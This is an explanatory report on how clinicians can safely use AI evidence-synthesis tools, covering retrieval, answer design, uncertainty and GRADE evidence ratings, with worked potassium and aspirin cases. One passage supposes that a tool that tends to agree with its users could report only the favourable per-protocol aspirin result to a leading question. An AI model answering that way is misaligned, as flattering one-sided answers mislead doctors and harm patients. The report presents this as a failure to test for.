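# Safe use of AI evidence synthesis by clinicians: showing uncertainty, tracing sources and keeping clinical judgement

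## How AI evidence-synthesis tools work and what safe use requires

An evidence-synthesis tool is software that answers a clinical question by finding published studies and guidelines and summarising them with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A doctor or nurse types a question in ordinary words and gets back a few paragraphs with links to the literature, usually within seconds. Clinicians used to look up answers in textbooks, journal databases or reference works that editors had written in advance. These tools generate a new answer to each question, so the clinician who asked is normally the first person to read it.

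Physicians now ask such tools millions of questions a week, according to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of US physicians reported using AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, making it the most common of the 17 uses listed.

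### The main tools and their use

OpenEvidence, which is free to verified US clinicians, searches journals and guidelines and has content agreements with publishers including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. It also has the best usage data of any of these tools, from a study that *JAMA* published in October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* adds that 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, asked questions over that period, and that by the end the average active user was asking 39.5 a month. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, but it did not fund the study.

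OpenEvidence's own figures are higher. The company claims to reach 65% of US physicians, and Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports more than 42 million queries (questions, not patients) in September 2026. Mint, citing an NBC News report from May, reports roughly 650,000 physicians. If 650,000 is 65%, the total is about a million physicians, and the 556,200 in the *JAMA* study are about 56% of them, even though that count includes everyone who asked a question in thirty months. Multiplying June's active users by 39.5 gives about 28 million questions, so 42 million in September would mean 50% growth in three months, unless the company also counts people whom the researchers left out. Use is very large either way, but a buyer should treat the 65% as a marketing figure.

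UpToDate Expert AI draws its answers only from UpToDate, Wolters Kluwer's long-established reference work, which more than 7,600 clinicians write and review, according to the company's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*. Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI searches the publisher's own books and journals plus licensed content from others. Over 300 hospitals were using it in February 2026, according to Elsevier's press release *Elsevier expands ClinicalKey AI with unrivaled full-text knowledge base and technology upgrades* (2026).

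General-purpose models with a search function are the other main kind of tool. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, promising cited answers from peer-reviewed sources. It also said that clinicians' use of ChatGPT had more than doubled in a year, a company figure reported in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The distinctions between products are already becoming less clear. Doximity (2026), a professional network for doctors with its own tool, Ask, announced in October that subscribers to both services would soon see an answer based on UpToDate content beside the one from Ask.

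Of the OpenEvidence queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Among physicians, 33.1% of queries were about treatment and management and 13.9% about diagnosis. Many queries fell outside the asker's own field. About 70% of surgeons' questions were on non-surgical topics, and 73% of anesthesiologists' questions were outside anesthesiology. Looking up unfamiliar topics is reasonable, but it means that clinicians often consult the tool on subjects where they are least able to notice a mistake.

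### One question, from typing to citation

Mint describes a physician who asked OpenEvidence whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medicine. An invented version of that case can show how such a tool works. The patient is 71 and takes a thiazide, a common blood-pressure drug that makes the kidneys excrete more salt and, with it, potassium. Her potassium is 2.4 millimoles per litre; the normal range starts at about 3.5. Her doctor types, "Is low potassium a normal side effect of thiazides?"

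Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from documents fetched for that question. Elsevier, for example, keeps its content in a searchable store and gives the model a few extracts from it when a user asks a question. Rhett Alden, chief technology officer of Elsevier Health Markets, told TechTarget that clinicians often assume the company trained a language model on this content, which it has not done.

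The tool begins by interpreting the query. CHAI's *ClinicalKey AI*, an entry in the product registry of the Coalition for Health AI, describes a step that interprets and expands the clinician's words before any search. For example, this step might turn "low potassium" into "hypokalaemia" and add "adverse effects". The tool can still end up answering the wrong question. The doctor needs to know whether a thiazide alone would explain a potassium level of 2.4, or whether she should look for another cause, such as vomiting, low magnesium or an overactive adrenal gland. But she typed only a question about whether thiazides lower potassium. A tool can correctly answer "yes", with excellent references, and still mislead her. Philip and Kurian (2026) likewise warn in *OpenEvidence*, a review for medical librarians, that the accuracy of an answer depends on how clearly the user asks the question.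 To address this, Wolters Kluwer has UpToDate Expert AI show its assumptions with the answer and prompt for missing context, which at least gives the doctor a chance to notice that the answer didn't take the level of 2.4 into account.

The next step is retrieval. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Developers choose a collection of documents, split them into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. The software converts the question in the same way and compares its vector with each passage's, typically by cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, the score is q·p / (|q||p|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software then gives the *k* highest-scoring passages to the language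 model.

That score measures similarity of meaning, not whether a passage comes from a large trial or a letter to the editor, so developers add other rules for choosing sources. According to Elsevier's product page, *Meet the all-new ClinicalKey AI, with expanded full-text content and upgraded features*, the system selects references primarily for relevance and, where possible, prioritises guidelines, meta-analyses and large randomised trials. The typical error at this step is to miss a relevant study. The paper may be absent from the collection, use different vocabulary, or rank seventeenth when the model receives only sixteen passages. Readers cannot tell from the finished answer that a study was missed.

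The language model then writes a summary from the retrieved passages, and it can misread a study. Suppose one passage reports a trial (also invented) of 1,000 people on thiazides, in which 80 had a potassium below 3.5 and 2 had a potassium below 2.5. The model could cite this paper for a correct summary, "Low potassium occurred in 8% of patients", or for a false one, "Levels like your patient's are common on this drug". The second is false for a patient whose potassium is below 2.5, because only 0.2% of people in the trial had a level that low, one fortieth of the 8% figure.

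Finally, the tool attaches citations or checks those the model produced while writing. The likely error is a citation that does not support its sentence. For example, a sentence about potassium may link to a paper on low sodium, or to a guideline that only mentions thiazides. Elsevier claims that ClinicalKey AI checks every assertion against its cited references in real time and traces each answer to the exact paragraph. That would catch the sodium paper but not an answer to the wrong question, because every sentence in such an answer can be fully supported by its source.

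Kim and colleagues are among the few to have measured several of these failures separately. Eighteen medical experts checked answers to 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Only 22% of the top sixteen retrieved passages were relevant, and the sixteen together supported just 33% of the statements that a correct answer had to contain. The models also selected poorly from these passages. GPT-4o used 49% of the relevant passages, and only 41% of the passages it cited were relevant. Roughly, this means that three or four of the sixteen passages per question are relevant, and the model uses about two of them along with two or three irrelevant ones. On some measures, answers were slightly worse with retrieval than without it, and the factual accuracy of GPT-4o's answers fell by up to 6%.

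Those percentages are not error rates for today's products, because the researchers tested old models (GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B) in a pipeline they built themselves, with sources that included Wikipedia. Two modest changes, filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the query before the search, also raised Llama's score on one set of medical exam questions by 12%. The finding that the steps fail independently still applies, and it bears on a claim about UpToDate Expert AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reports the claim that closing the tool off from the wider web eliminates the chance of hallucination (a model's invention of facts). A closed, well-edited collection keeps bad documents from reaching the model, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses the good ones. GPT-4o left half of the relevant passages it received unused.

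### Three uncertainties in one answer

Evidence-based medicine means basing decisions about care on the best available research, the clinician's expertise and the patient's values. Research alone is usually not enough, as Post, Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Clinically meaningful evidence in the age of AI*. Many questions have only weak evidence or none, and even a sound result has to suit the person being treated. The article promotes UpToDate, but its view on this point is standard, and Gordon Guyatt, a leading figure in the field, is a co-author.

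Seen this way, the doctor with the potassium question faces three separate uncertainties.

She does not know how good the studies are. The rate of severe potassium loss, for example, may come from one small trial that excluded people over 70. Methodologists rate this certainty of evidence with a procedure called GRADE. Doctors who spoke to NBC News warned that OpenEvidence can overstate conclusions from limited studies. Doximity says in its announcement that available research cannot answer nearly one in four medical questions, but it gives no source for this figure.

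The clinician also does not know whether the tool has summarised the studies correctly. This is a separate question from the quality of the studies, because a tool can misreport a good trial or accurately report a poor one.

The clinician also does not know whether the findings apply to this patient, who is 71, may have been vomiting for three days, and may take a second drug that lowers potassium. Vendors are working on this by connecting their tools to medical records. The CHAI entry for ClinicalKey AI, released in March 2026, lists questions that need patient records as out of scope. By November, 56 clinicians at four sites were testing the product with patient charts, according to Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026), though the early evaluations measured only how useful those clinicians found it. ASCO AI in Oncology's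 *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a similar connection to ChatGPT for Healthcare, its version for institutions. A chart can show the second drug, but it probably won't mention the vomiting if nobody has recorded it. It also cannot settle whether the people in a trial were similar enough to this patient for the result to apply.

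A fluent answer can obscure whether the uncertainty lies in the studies, the summary of them, or their fit to the patient. For example, a reader given "Thiazides commonly cause low potassium, and monitoring is usually sufficient" with a footnote cannot tell which part is uncertain. Each problem needs a different response. If the studies are weak, rereading them will not help, and the doctor has to decide under uncertainty and perhaps tell the patient so. If the summary is doubtful, two minutes with the source will settle it. If the fit is doubtful, she needs to reassess the patient. A single label such as "high confidence" would not show her which of these to do.

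### What a safe tool has to do

Four requirements follow, and the rest of the report examines them.

The tool should synthesise the evidence rather than tell the doctor what to do. An instruction such as "Stop the thiazide" hides the steps that led to it. If the tool reports what the studies found, in whom and how often, the doctor can notice that her patient's level is far outside the usual range.

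An AI evidence-synthesis tool should explicitly show the strength of the studies, the confidence level it assigns to its summary, and any missing evidence or patient data, such as a trial that nobody has run or a magnesium level that nobody has measured.

Clinicians must be able to trace each statement in an AI synthesis to the exact passage behind it, and that passage must support the statement. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article for Swiss doctors, relays a warning from the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study: a reference does not guarantee that the tool interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

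Clinicians must control the decision in practice as well as formally. They need enough information and time to disagree with the tool's answer, and the tool's design must counter automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement should override it.

Vendors already publish disclaimers that appear to cover much of what safe use requires. OpenEvidence's terms of use, as quoted by Philip and Kurian, state that it "does not offer medical advice, diagnosis, or treatment". The CHAI entry for ClinicalKey AI tells users to verify all responses against primary sources and clinical judgment. OpenAI describes its product as support for clinicians, not a replacement for their judgment. These statements are reasonable and tell new users what the products are for, but they can't help anyone decide which answers to check, because the same disclaimer accompanies a faithful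 summary of ten trials and a misreading of one. A disclaimer also doesn't make a definitive answer more cautious, add information about the evidence, or fix broken citations.

The instruction to verify answers also leaves the checking to clinicians without making it any easier. The average OpenEvidence user asks 39.5 questions a month. If verifying an answer means opening two papers and spending five minutes on each, clinicians who turned to the tool because they had no time to read the papers would spend more than six and a half hours a month verifying every answer.

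## Writing an answer that summarises evidence instead of giving a verdict

Suppose a 68-year-old with no cardiovascular disease has a coronary calcium score of 400 and asks their doctor about taking daily aspirin. The score comes from a CT scan and measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of the plaques that cause heart attacks. Specialists often treat a score of 100 as the point where preventive drugs become more worthwhile. An evidence-synthesis tool could give a verdict or lay out the evidence so that the doctor and patient can reach their own.

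### The parts of a good answer

A good answer starts by restating the question as the tool interpreted it. Clinicians have a standard form for this called PICO (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome). Here the patient is a 68-year-old without cardiovascular disease, the intervention is low-dose aspirin, the comparison is no aspirin, and the outcomes are heart attacks, strokes, bleeding and death. The restatement takes one line and lets the doctor see in seconds whether the tool has answered the wrong question, as in the potassium example.

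The answer then lists the options, including any that the doctor did not ask about. For example, someone with a score of 400 also has to decide whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

The answer should then give the benefits and harms of each option in absolute numbers. Post and colleagues warn that AI tools may highlight results that are statistically significant but clinically trivial, and relative figures make this worse. The US Preventive Services Task Force's 2022 recommendation, *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease*, reports that low-dose aspirin lowered the odds of a non-fatal heart attack by 12% and raised the odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58%. The doctor needs the starting risks to weigh that benefit against that harm, because the percentages alone suggest that aspirin does far more harm than good. Suppose that, of 1,000 people not taking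 aspirin, 100 would have a heart attack over ten years and 20 would have a major bleed (invented figures). Aspirin would then prevent about 11 heart attacks and cause about 11 bleeds. If 200 would have had a heart attack, it would prevent about 20 and still cause about 11 bleeds.

Each outcome also needs its own certainty rating (the next section explains how methodologists derive these). The estimate for gastrointestinal bleeding comes from ten trials with 119,130 participants, but the claim that people with high calcium scores gain more from aspirin than they lose comes from modelling on observational data. A single rating for the whole answer would be wrong for at least one of them.

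An answer can be good even when the evidence is weak. Trip Database, a medical search service, has designed separate scores for the strength of the evidence and the quality of the answer. Its example question is whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as petroleum jelly. Almost no direct evidence exists, so the evidence scores 1 out of 3. The answer still scores 3 because it explains the chemical difference and states plainly that direct comparisons are lacking.

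If sources disagree, the answer should report the disagreement and, where possible, the reason for it. It should also say who the studies included. For example, *Coronary CT Angiography Guided Medical Therapy in Subclinical Atherosclerosis* reports that the main analysis of aspirin and calcium scores included 3,540 people and excluded anyone already taking aspirin, at high risk of bleeding or over 70, so a 68-year-old would be near its upper age limit.

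The last part lists what would change the answer, such as a past ulcer or a second drug that increases bleeding. Doctors may find this part the most useful, because it shows them what to ask the patient.

### Three formats and how people use them

A tool can present its findings as a single recommendation, a ranked list, or a set of options with the evidence for and against each. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed the last format in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it "evaluative AI". The software can filter out unlikely options and suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any. The user chooses an option to examine, and the software supplies the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that this would make people less likely to follow bad advice or reject good advice. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to skin-cancer images,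 with evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the format on 302 members of the public. Participants judged whether each of twelve houses had a low, medium or high price, with help from a statistical model. For each feature of a house, such as its age, the software calculated a weight of evidence, log(P(feature | price band) / P(feature | other bands)). A positive weight supports that price band and a negative weight counts against it. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it, another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and the last saw the evidence for all three price bands without a prediction.

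| What participants saw | Matched the model when it was wrong | Departed from the model when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with its evidence | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for and against every option | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence for every option greatly reduced the influence of wrong predictions. Participants rejected slightly more correct predictions, and the time they took did not differ significantly. In the middle row, where the result was poor, participants who could not tell which price the evidence supported tended to ignore it, so a tool that withholds its recommendation has to tie each finding to an option. The format can also mislead. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the true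 price was high.

How much the format helps depends on how often the software is wrong. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. Compared with giving a recommendation, showing evidence for every option prevented at most 21 mistakes per 100 wrong predictions and added about 7 mistakes per 100 correct predictions. If those rates held for other models, the gains and losses would be equal when a model was wrong about a quarter of the time. For a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, a plain recommendation would lead to about five fewer mistakes per 100 decisions.

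This is a serious argument for recommendations from accurate tools, but it depends on the assumptions that every question has one right answer and that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Unlike the true price of a house, the right choice about aspirin depends partly on how much the patient fears a heart attack compared with a bleed. Doctors may also use evidence differently from members of the public guessing house prices.

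Le and colleagues did not test a ranked list. Ranking works well for diagnosis, because the software can order the candidates by probability. It works less well for treatment, because any order implies a decision the patient hasn't made yet about how bad a bleed is compared with a heart attack. Busy doctors are also likely to read the first item as the recommendation. The number of options also matters in US law, as the section on legal tests explains.

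Some questions do need a direct answer. A doctor treating anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, needs to know the dose of adrenaline and where to inject it, and has no time for a comparison with antihistamines. The aspirin question also becomes simpler if the patient had a bleeding ulcer last year. In June, the American College of Cardiology announced a statement on aspirin and related drugs (ACC, 2026). Its recommendations, reproduced by Guideline Central (2026), link aspirin to net harm in people at high risk of bleeding, regardless of calcium score. Both US bodies are against aspirin for such a patient, so the tool's answer should open with that and list the sources underneath.

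A reasonable rule is for the tool to answer directly if current guidelines agree and the choice does not depend on the patient's preferences or on facts it lacks. In an emergency, the tool should give the direct answer first, even if facts are missing.

### Aspirin at 68 with a calcium score of 400

A definitive answer to the original question might be: "No. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends against starting aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke at 60 or older." This accurately reports the recommendation, and the citation would support it. A tool that retrieved a different source could give an equally definitive answer in favour of aspirin. According to *The role of coronary artery calcium in allocating pharmacotherapy for primary prevention*, the Society of Cardiovascular CT recommends strong consideration of aspirin for most people with a calcium score above 100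 and no elevated risk of bleeding.

*Contemporary use of coronary artery calcium for the allocation of aspirin* (Verghese, Manubolu and Budoff, 2022) gives figures for people with calcium scores of 400 or more and a 10-year cardiovascular risk of 5–20%. Treating 97 of them with aspirin would prevent one cardiovascular event (the number needed to treat), and treating 229 would cause one extra bleed (the number needed to harm). Per 1,000 people treated, that is about 10 events prevented and 4 bleeds caused. The review doesn't give the time span, although an earlier analysis of the same cohort used five years.

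A synthesised answer could then read:

> I take the question to be whether a 68-year-old with no cardiovascular disease and a calcium score of 400 should start low-dose aspirin. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against starting aspirin at 60 or older, but in 2026 the ACC wrote that it "might be considered" between 40 and 70 for people with higher cardiovascular risk and no increased risk of bleeding. Pooled trials in people without cardiovascular disease found fewer non-fatal heart attacks and strokes with aspirin, more major bleeding, and no significant difference in deaths. For people with scores of 400 or more and a 10-year risk of 5–20%, researchers estimated about 10 fewer cardiovascular events and 4 more bleeds per 1,000 people treated (time span not stated). That estimate is less certain because it comes from a model based on an observational study, which left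 out people over 70 or at high risk of bleeding. As of 2022, no randomised trial had tested the use of calcium scores to decide who takes aspirin. A statin is a separate option, and US guidelines recommend cholesterol-lowering treatment at this score for people at intermediate risk. A past ulcer or bleed, a strong wish to avoid bleeding, or use of an anticoagulant, steroids or regular anti-inflammatory painkillers would count against aspirin. A high calculated cardiovascular risk, or a greater fear of a heart attack than of a bleed, would count in its favour.

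The definitive "no" leaves out most of this, including that the Task Force based its cut-off on age and did not consider calcium scores. It also omits how close the decision is. The panel commissioned a model of lifetime outcomes, measured partly in quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health). Among people with a 10-year risk of 20% who started aspirin in their sixties, men gained 16.3 quality-adjusted life-years per 1,000 people and women gained 19.1, which is six or seven quality-adjusted days per person. Women at 15% risk gained 11.6 quality-adjusted life-years per 1,000 but lost 7.2 years of life, so on average each woman gained about four quality-adjusted days but died nearly three days earlier.

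"No net benefit" is a fair summary of such small numbers for a national recommendation, but a patient who has watched a parent live with a stroke might weigh them differently. Age also matters, because the model shows losses for nearly every group that started in their seventies, and this patient is two years from 70.

The 10-to-4 estimate is also uncertain. The number needed to harm is 229 both for people with scores of 100 or more and for those with scores of 400 or more, which suggests that the analysis assumed the same bleeding risk whatever the score. Yet Health Imaging reports that, in the Dallas Heart Study, people with scores above 100 had about three times the bleeding risk of people with a score of zero. Verghese and colleagues point out that this link weakens after adjustment for other risk factors. If people with scores above 400 bled twice as often as the analysis assumes, aspirin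 would cause about 9 bleeds per 1,000 people, close to the 10 events it prevents. An older estimate in *Coronary artery calcium score* is lower, at one major bleed for every 442 people over five years, or about 2 per 1,000.

The most important omission from the verdict on aspirin may be a prompt to discuss a statin, which is likely to do more for this patient. In the same article's five-year figures for people with scores above 100, doctors would have to treat 24 people with a statin to prevent one cardiovascular event, compared with 92 to 173 with aspirin. Those numbers come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* includes the recommendation to start cholesterol-lowering treatment in intermediate-risk adults with any score above zero, particularly from 100 upwards.

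### How summaries go wrong

Language models often state a finding more broadly than the study did. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It checked whether the summaries turned results about specific participants into claims about a whole category of people, changed the past tense to the present, or turned findings into advice. In one trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group, although the original conclusion included no claim about safety.

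Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Llama 3.3. Instructions to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The odds of a broad conclusion were also almost five times higher in several models' summaries than in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new papers for doctors.

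These are not error rates for current clinical tools. Developers have replaced the tested models several times since, and the researchers gave each model a text to summarise instead of a question to research. They also coded strictly, counting a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" as a broader claim, although it would mislead few doctors. Turning a finding into advice is more dangerous, and human editors do it too. The ACC wrote that aspirin "might be considered" between the ages of 40 and 70, but NEJM Clinician wrote that it "is recommended", just after a sentence that calls its net benefit limited. A tool that retrieved this summary instead of the original statement would repeat the stronger wording, and the cited source would match it.

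To avoid overgeneralising, an answer should describe the study behind each finding. "Aspirin benefits people with high calcium scores" should be "In a model based on 3,540 people aged 70 or under, the estimated benefits of aspirin exceeded its harms at scores of 100 or more." Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. They also found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's wording is). Both changes are easy to make, but buyers should ask for test results, since the instruction to be accurate also seemed sensible and did not work.

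Omitted harms are harder to detect than exaggerated benefits. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on a table of 159 cancer trial records. When a language model read the table and chose the trials itself, it missed about one relevant record in ten. The paper's own system used a database query to choose them and missed fewer than one in a hundred. Readers can't see a missing harm any more than a missing study, so a tool should include a section on harms in every answer about treatment. If it finds no data on a harm such as bleeding, it should write "the retrieved studies did not report bleeding" instead of leaving it out.

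A leading question can produce a one-sided answer even when every sentence in it is true. ARRIVE, a trial of 12,546 people that Verghese and colleagues review, found no significant difference in cardiovascular events between aspirin and placebo. Among participants who kept to their assigned treatment, however, there were 37 heart attacks on aspirin and 72 on placebo, a 47% reduction. This comparison is less reliable because people who keep taking their pills may differ from those who stop. If a doctor asks, "How much does aspirin reduce heart attacks?", a tool that tends to agree with its users could report the 47% and leave out the main result. Buyers can test for this by asking why a patient should take aspirin, then why the same patient should avoid it, and checking that both answers contain the same numbers.

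A summary can also be too even-handed. For a 75-year-old, the Task Force recommends against starting aspirin, the ACC advises against routine use, and ASPREE, a trial in older people, found more major bleeding and no reduction in cardiovascular events. An answer that gave equal space to one favourable observational study would suggest substantial disagreement where there is very little. The tool should state what kind of evidence supports each position, and how much there is, next to that position.

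These additions make the answer longer, and doctors may not read a long answer between patients. The sample answer above is about 240 words long and takes roughly a minute to read. A tool could show the restated question, the guideline positions and the absolute numbers first, and let the doctor open the rest. If the answer is still too long, designers should cut the background on how aspirin works before they cut the bleeding figures or the list of people the studies excluded.

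## Rating and showing the strength of the published evidence

The sample answer on aspirin described one of its estimates as "less certain" than the others. Two writers could use that phrase for very different bodies of evidence. The standard way to make it precise is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which methodologists began developing in 2000. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. Vendors have started to automate this kind of rating, but little published evidence so far shows that the results match the ratings trained people would give.

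### How GRADE works

Raters start with a question in PICO form and list the outcomes that matter most to patients. For each outcome, they take the best available estimate of the effect in absolute terms, ideally from a systematic review, which finds and combines all the research on a question. They then decide how confident to be in that estimate.

The starting level depends on study design. Randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, start at high. Evidence that includes observational data starts at low, because people who take a drug differ from people who don't in ways that researchers cannot fully adjust for. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, which Guyatt co-wrote, lists five problems for which raters can take off one or two levels:

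- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies could have distorted the results.
- Imprecision: the right decision would differ between the two ends of the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data), or there were few events.
- Inconsistency: the studies found different effects.
- Indirectness: the studies tested different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
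- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared in print.

Raters can occasionally add levels, usually to observational evidence, for three reasons: the effect is very large, it increases with dose, or remaining confounding would have made it look smaller than it is. Each outcome ends up at one of four levels. The wording in the last column comes from *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews that follows GRADE's advice on phrasing.

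| Certainty | What it means | How to write it |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is similar to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | "probably reduces" |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different | "very uncertain" |

### Rating the aspirin estimate

The following rating is an illustration, not a published judgement. The question is whether low-dose aspirin reduces cardiovascular events in people with a calcium score of 400 or more and no cardiovascular disease. The estimate of about 10 fewer events per 1,000 people comes from a model that uses an observational study, so its rating starts at low.

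The starting level already allows for confounding, so the rater takes nothing further off for risk of bias. Inconsistency doesn't apply because there is only one cohort. Its participants resembled the patient, and we can suppose there is no sign of publication bias. Suppose the confidence interval runs from 2 to 18 fewer events (invented figures). Aspirin also causes about 4 extra bleeds per 1,000. For a patient who minds a bleed as much as a heart attack, aspirin would do more harm than good if it prevented only 2 events, but more good than harm if it prevented 18. The rater therefore takes off one level for imprecision, which makes the certainty very low.

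None of the reasons for rating up applies. The estimated benefit grows with the calcium score because people with higher scores start at higher risk. This does not count as a dose-response relationship, because the relevant dose is the dose of aspirin.

A second rater could reasonably rate the certainty as low. Models of this kind usually take a drug's relative effect from randomised trials and apply it to the event rates in a cohort. A rater who gave more weight to the trials would start at high, take off one level for indirectness because the trials did not select people by calcium score, and take off another for imprecision. The first rater could also have reached low by using a different threshold. The GRADE Working Group defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. If the threshold is "any benefit at all" instead of "more than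 4 events prevented", an interval of 2 to 18 doesn't cross it, so the rater would not take off a level for imprecision.

GRADE's developers accept this subjectivity. BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and presents GRADE as a way to make their reasoning visible. Here the disagreement would change the answer from "aspirin may reduce cardiovascular events" to "the effect of aspirin is very uncertain". A tool that shows only the certainty level hides the judgements behind it, which a doctor might dispute.

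The rating for major gastrointestinal bleeding starts at high because the estimate comes from randomised trials, though raters might lower it to moderate for indirectness in people with high calcium scores. When raters need one overall level, they usually take the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision, which here is very low. A doctor who saw only that overall level could conclude that the harm is as uncertain as the benefit.

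### From certainty to a recommendation

*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that a systematic review should end with a rating of the certainty of the evidence, while guideline panels separately decide how strongly to recommend something. A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed people would make the same choice, and a weak one means that their choices would vary. A weak recommendation is more likely when certainty is low, benefits and harms are closely balanced, patients value the outcomes differently, or costs are high.

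High certainty can therefore go with a weak recommendation. In the invented example from the previous section, aspirin prevented 11 heart attacks and caused 11 major bleeds per 1,000 people. Even if very large trials established both numbers beyond reasonable doubt, different patients would still make different choices. A "high certainty" badge beside the word "aspirin" would look like an endorsement. The badge should go next to the number ("11 fewer heart attacks per 1,000, high certainty"), with the strength of any recommendation on a separate line that names the panel that made it.

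### Automated letter grades

In July, OpenEvidence (2026) launched EvidenceGrade, which rates the published evidence behind its answers in real time. The company reasonably justifies it on the grounds that formal evidence reviews exist for only a fraction of the questions doctors ask.

OpenEvidence first checks whether a question can be reduced to a clear claim that evidence could settle. It filters out requests for definitions or summaries, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*. It then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the company's founder said that the model weighs study design, consistency and precision across sources, and how directly the evidence applies.

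The letters run from A, for the best achievable study designs, through B (moderate) and C (limited) to D, for case reports, laboratory work and similar evidence. U means that the software could not assign a grade. TechTarget reports that each cited paper receives a letter, while Fierce Healthcare describes a final letter for the answer. Buyers should ask which design the product uses, because the two fail in different ways.

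These letters don't correspond to GRADE levels. Grade B includes observational evidence applied to a question about treatment, which GRADE would initially rate as low certainty. The aspirin estimate could therefore get a B, or "moderate", from EvidenceGrade and "very low" from a GRADE panel. Grade A can also rest on current guidelines with strong recommendations, whereas GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of recommendations. A panel may recommend something strongly for reasons other than certainty, and the software would then count the panel's decision as evidence.

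OpenEvidence claims only that its method "builds on" GRADE and calls it a starting point. The GRADE Working Group expects raters who say they used GRADE to consider every reason for rating evidence down or up, rate each important outcome and work from systematic reviews. It also discourages "modified GRADE approaches". A single letter grade for an answer that covers heart attacks, bleeding and deaths can't meet the requirement to rate each important outcome.

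In a later press release, OpenEvidence (2026) argued that the strength of the underlying evidence determines how trustworthy an answer is, rather than the number of reviewers who approve it. This is only partly right, because an answer that misreported an excellent trial would still receive an A grade.

### Rating papers instead of a body of evidence

GRADE applies to all the studies of an outcome together, so some of its criteria lose their meaning when software rates papers one at a time.

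Several trials that are each imprecise can together provide fairly precise evidence. Suppose five trials each give a drug to 200 people and a placebo to another 200, and each records 14 events on the drug and 20 on placebo (invented figures). Each trial then shows 30 fewer events per 1,000 people on the drug, with a confidence interval from 85 fewer to 25 more, so someone rating each paper separately would mark all five as imprecise. Pooling the trials narrows the interval to between 54 and 6 fewer.

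Grading each paper separately can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If three excellent trials find a benefit and three equally good ones find harm, all six papers deserve a high grade, and a doctor would see only high grades for a question that is still unsettled. Inconsistency, like most of the evidence for publication bias, shows up only when studies are compared.

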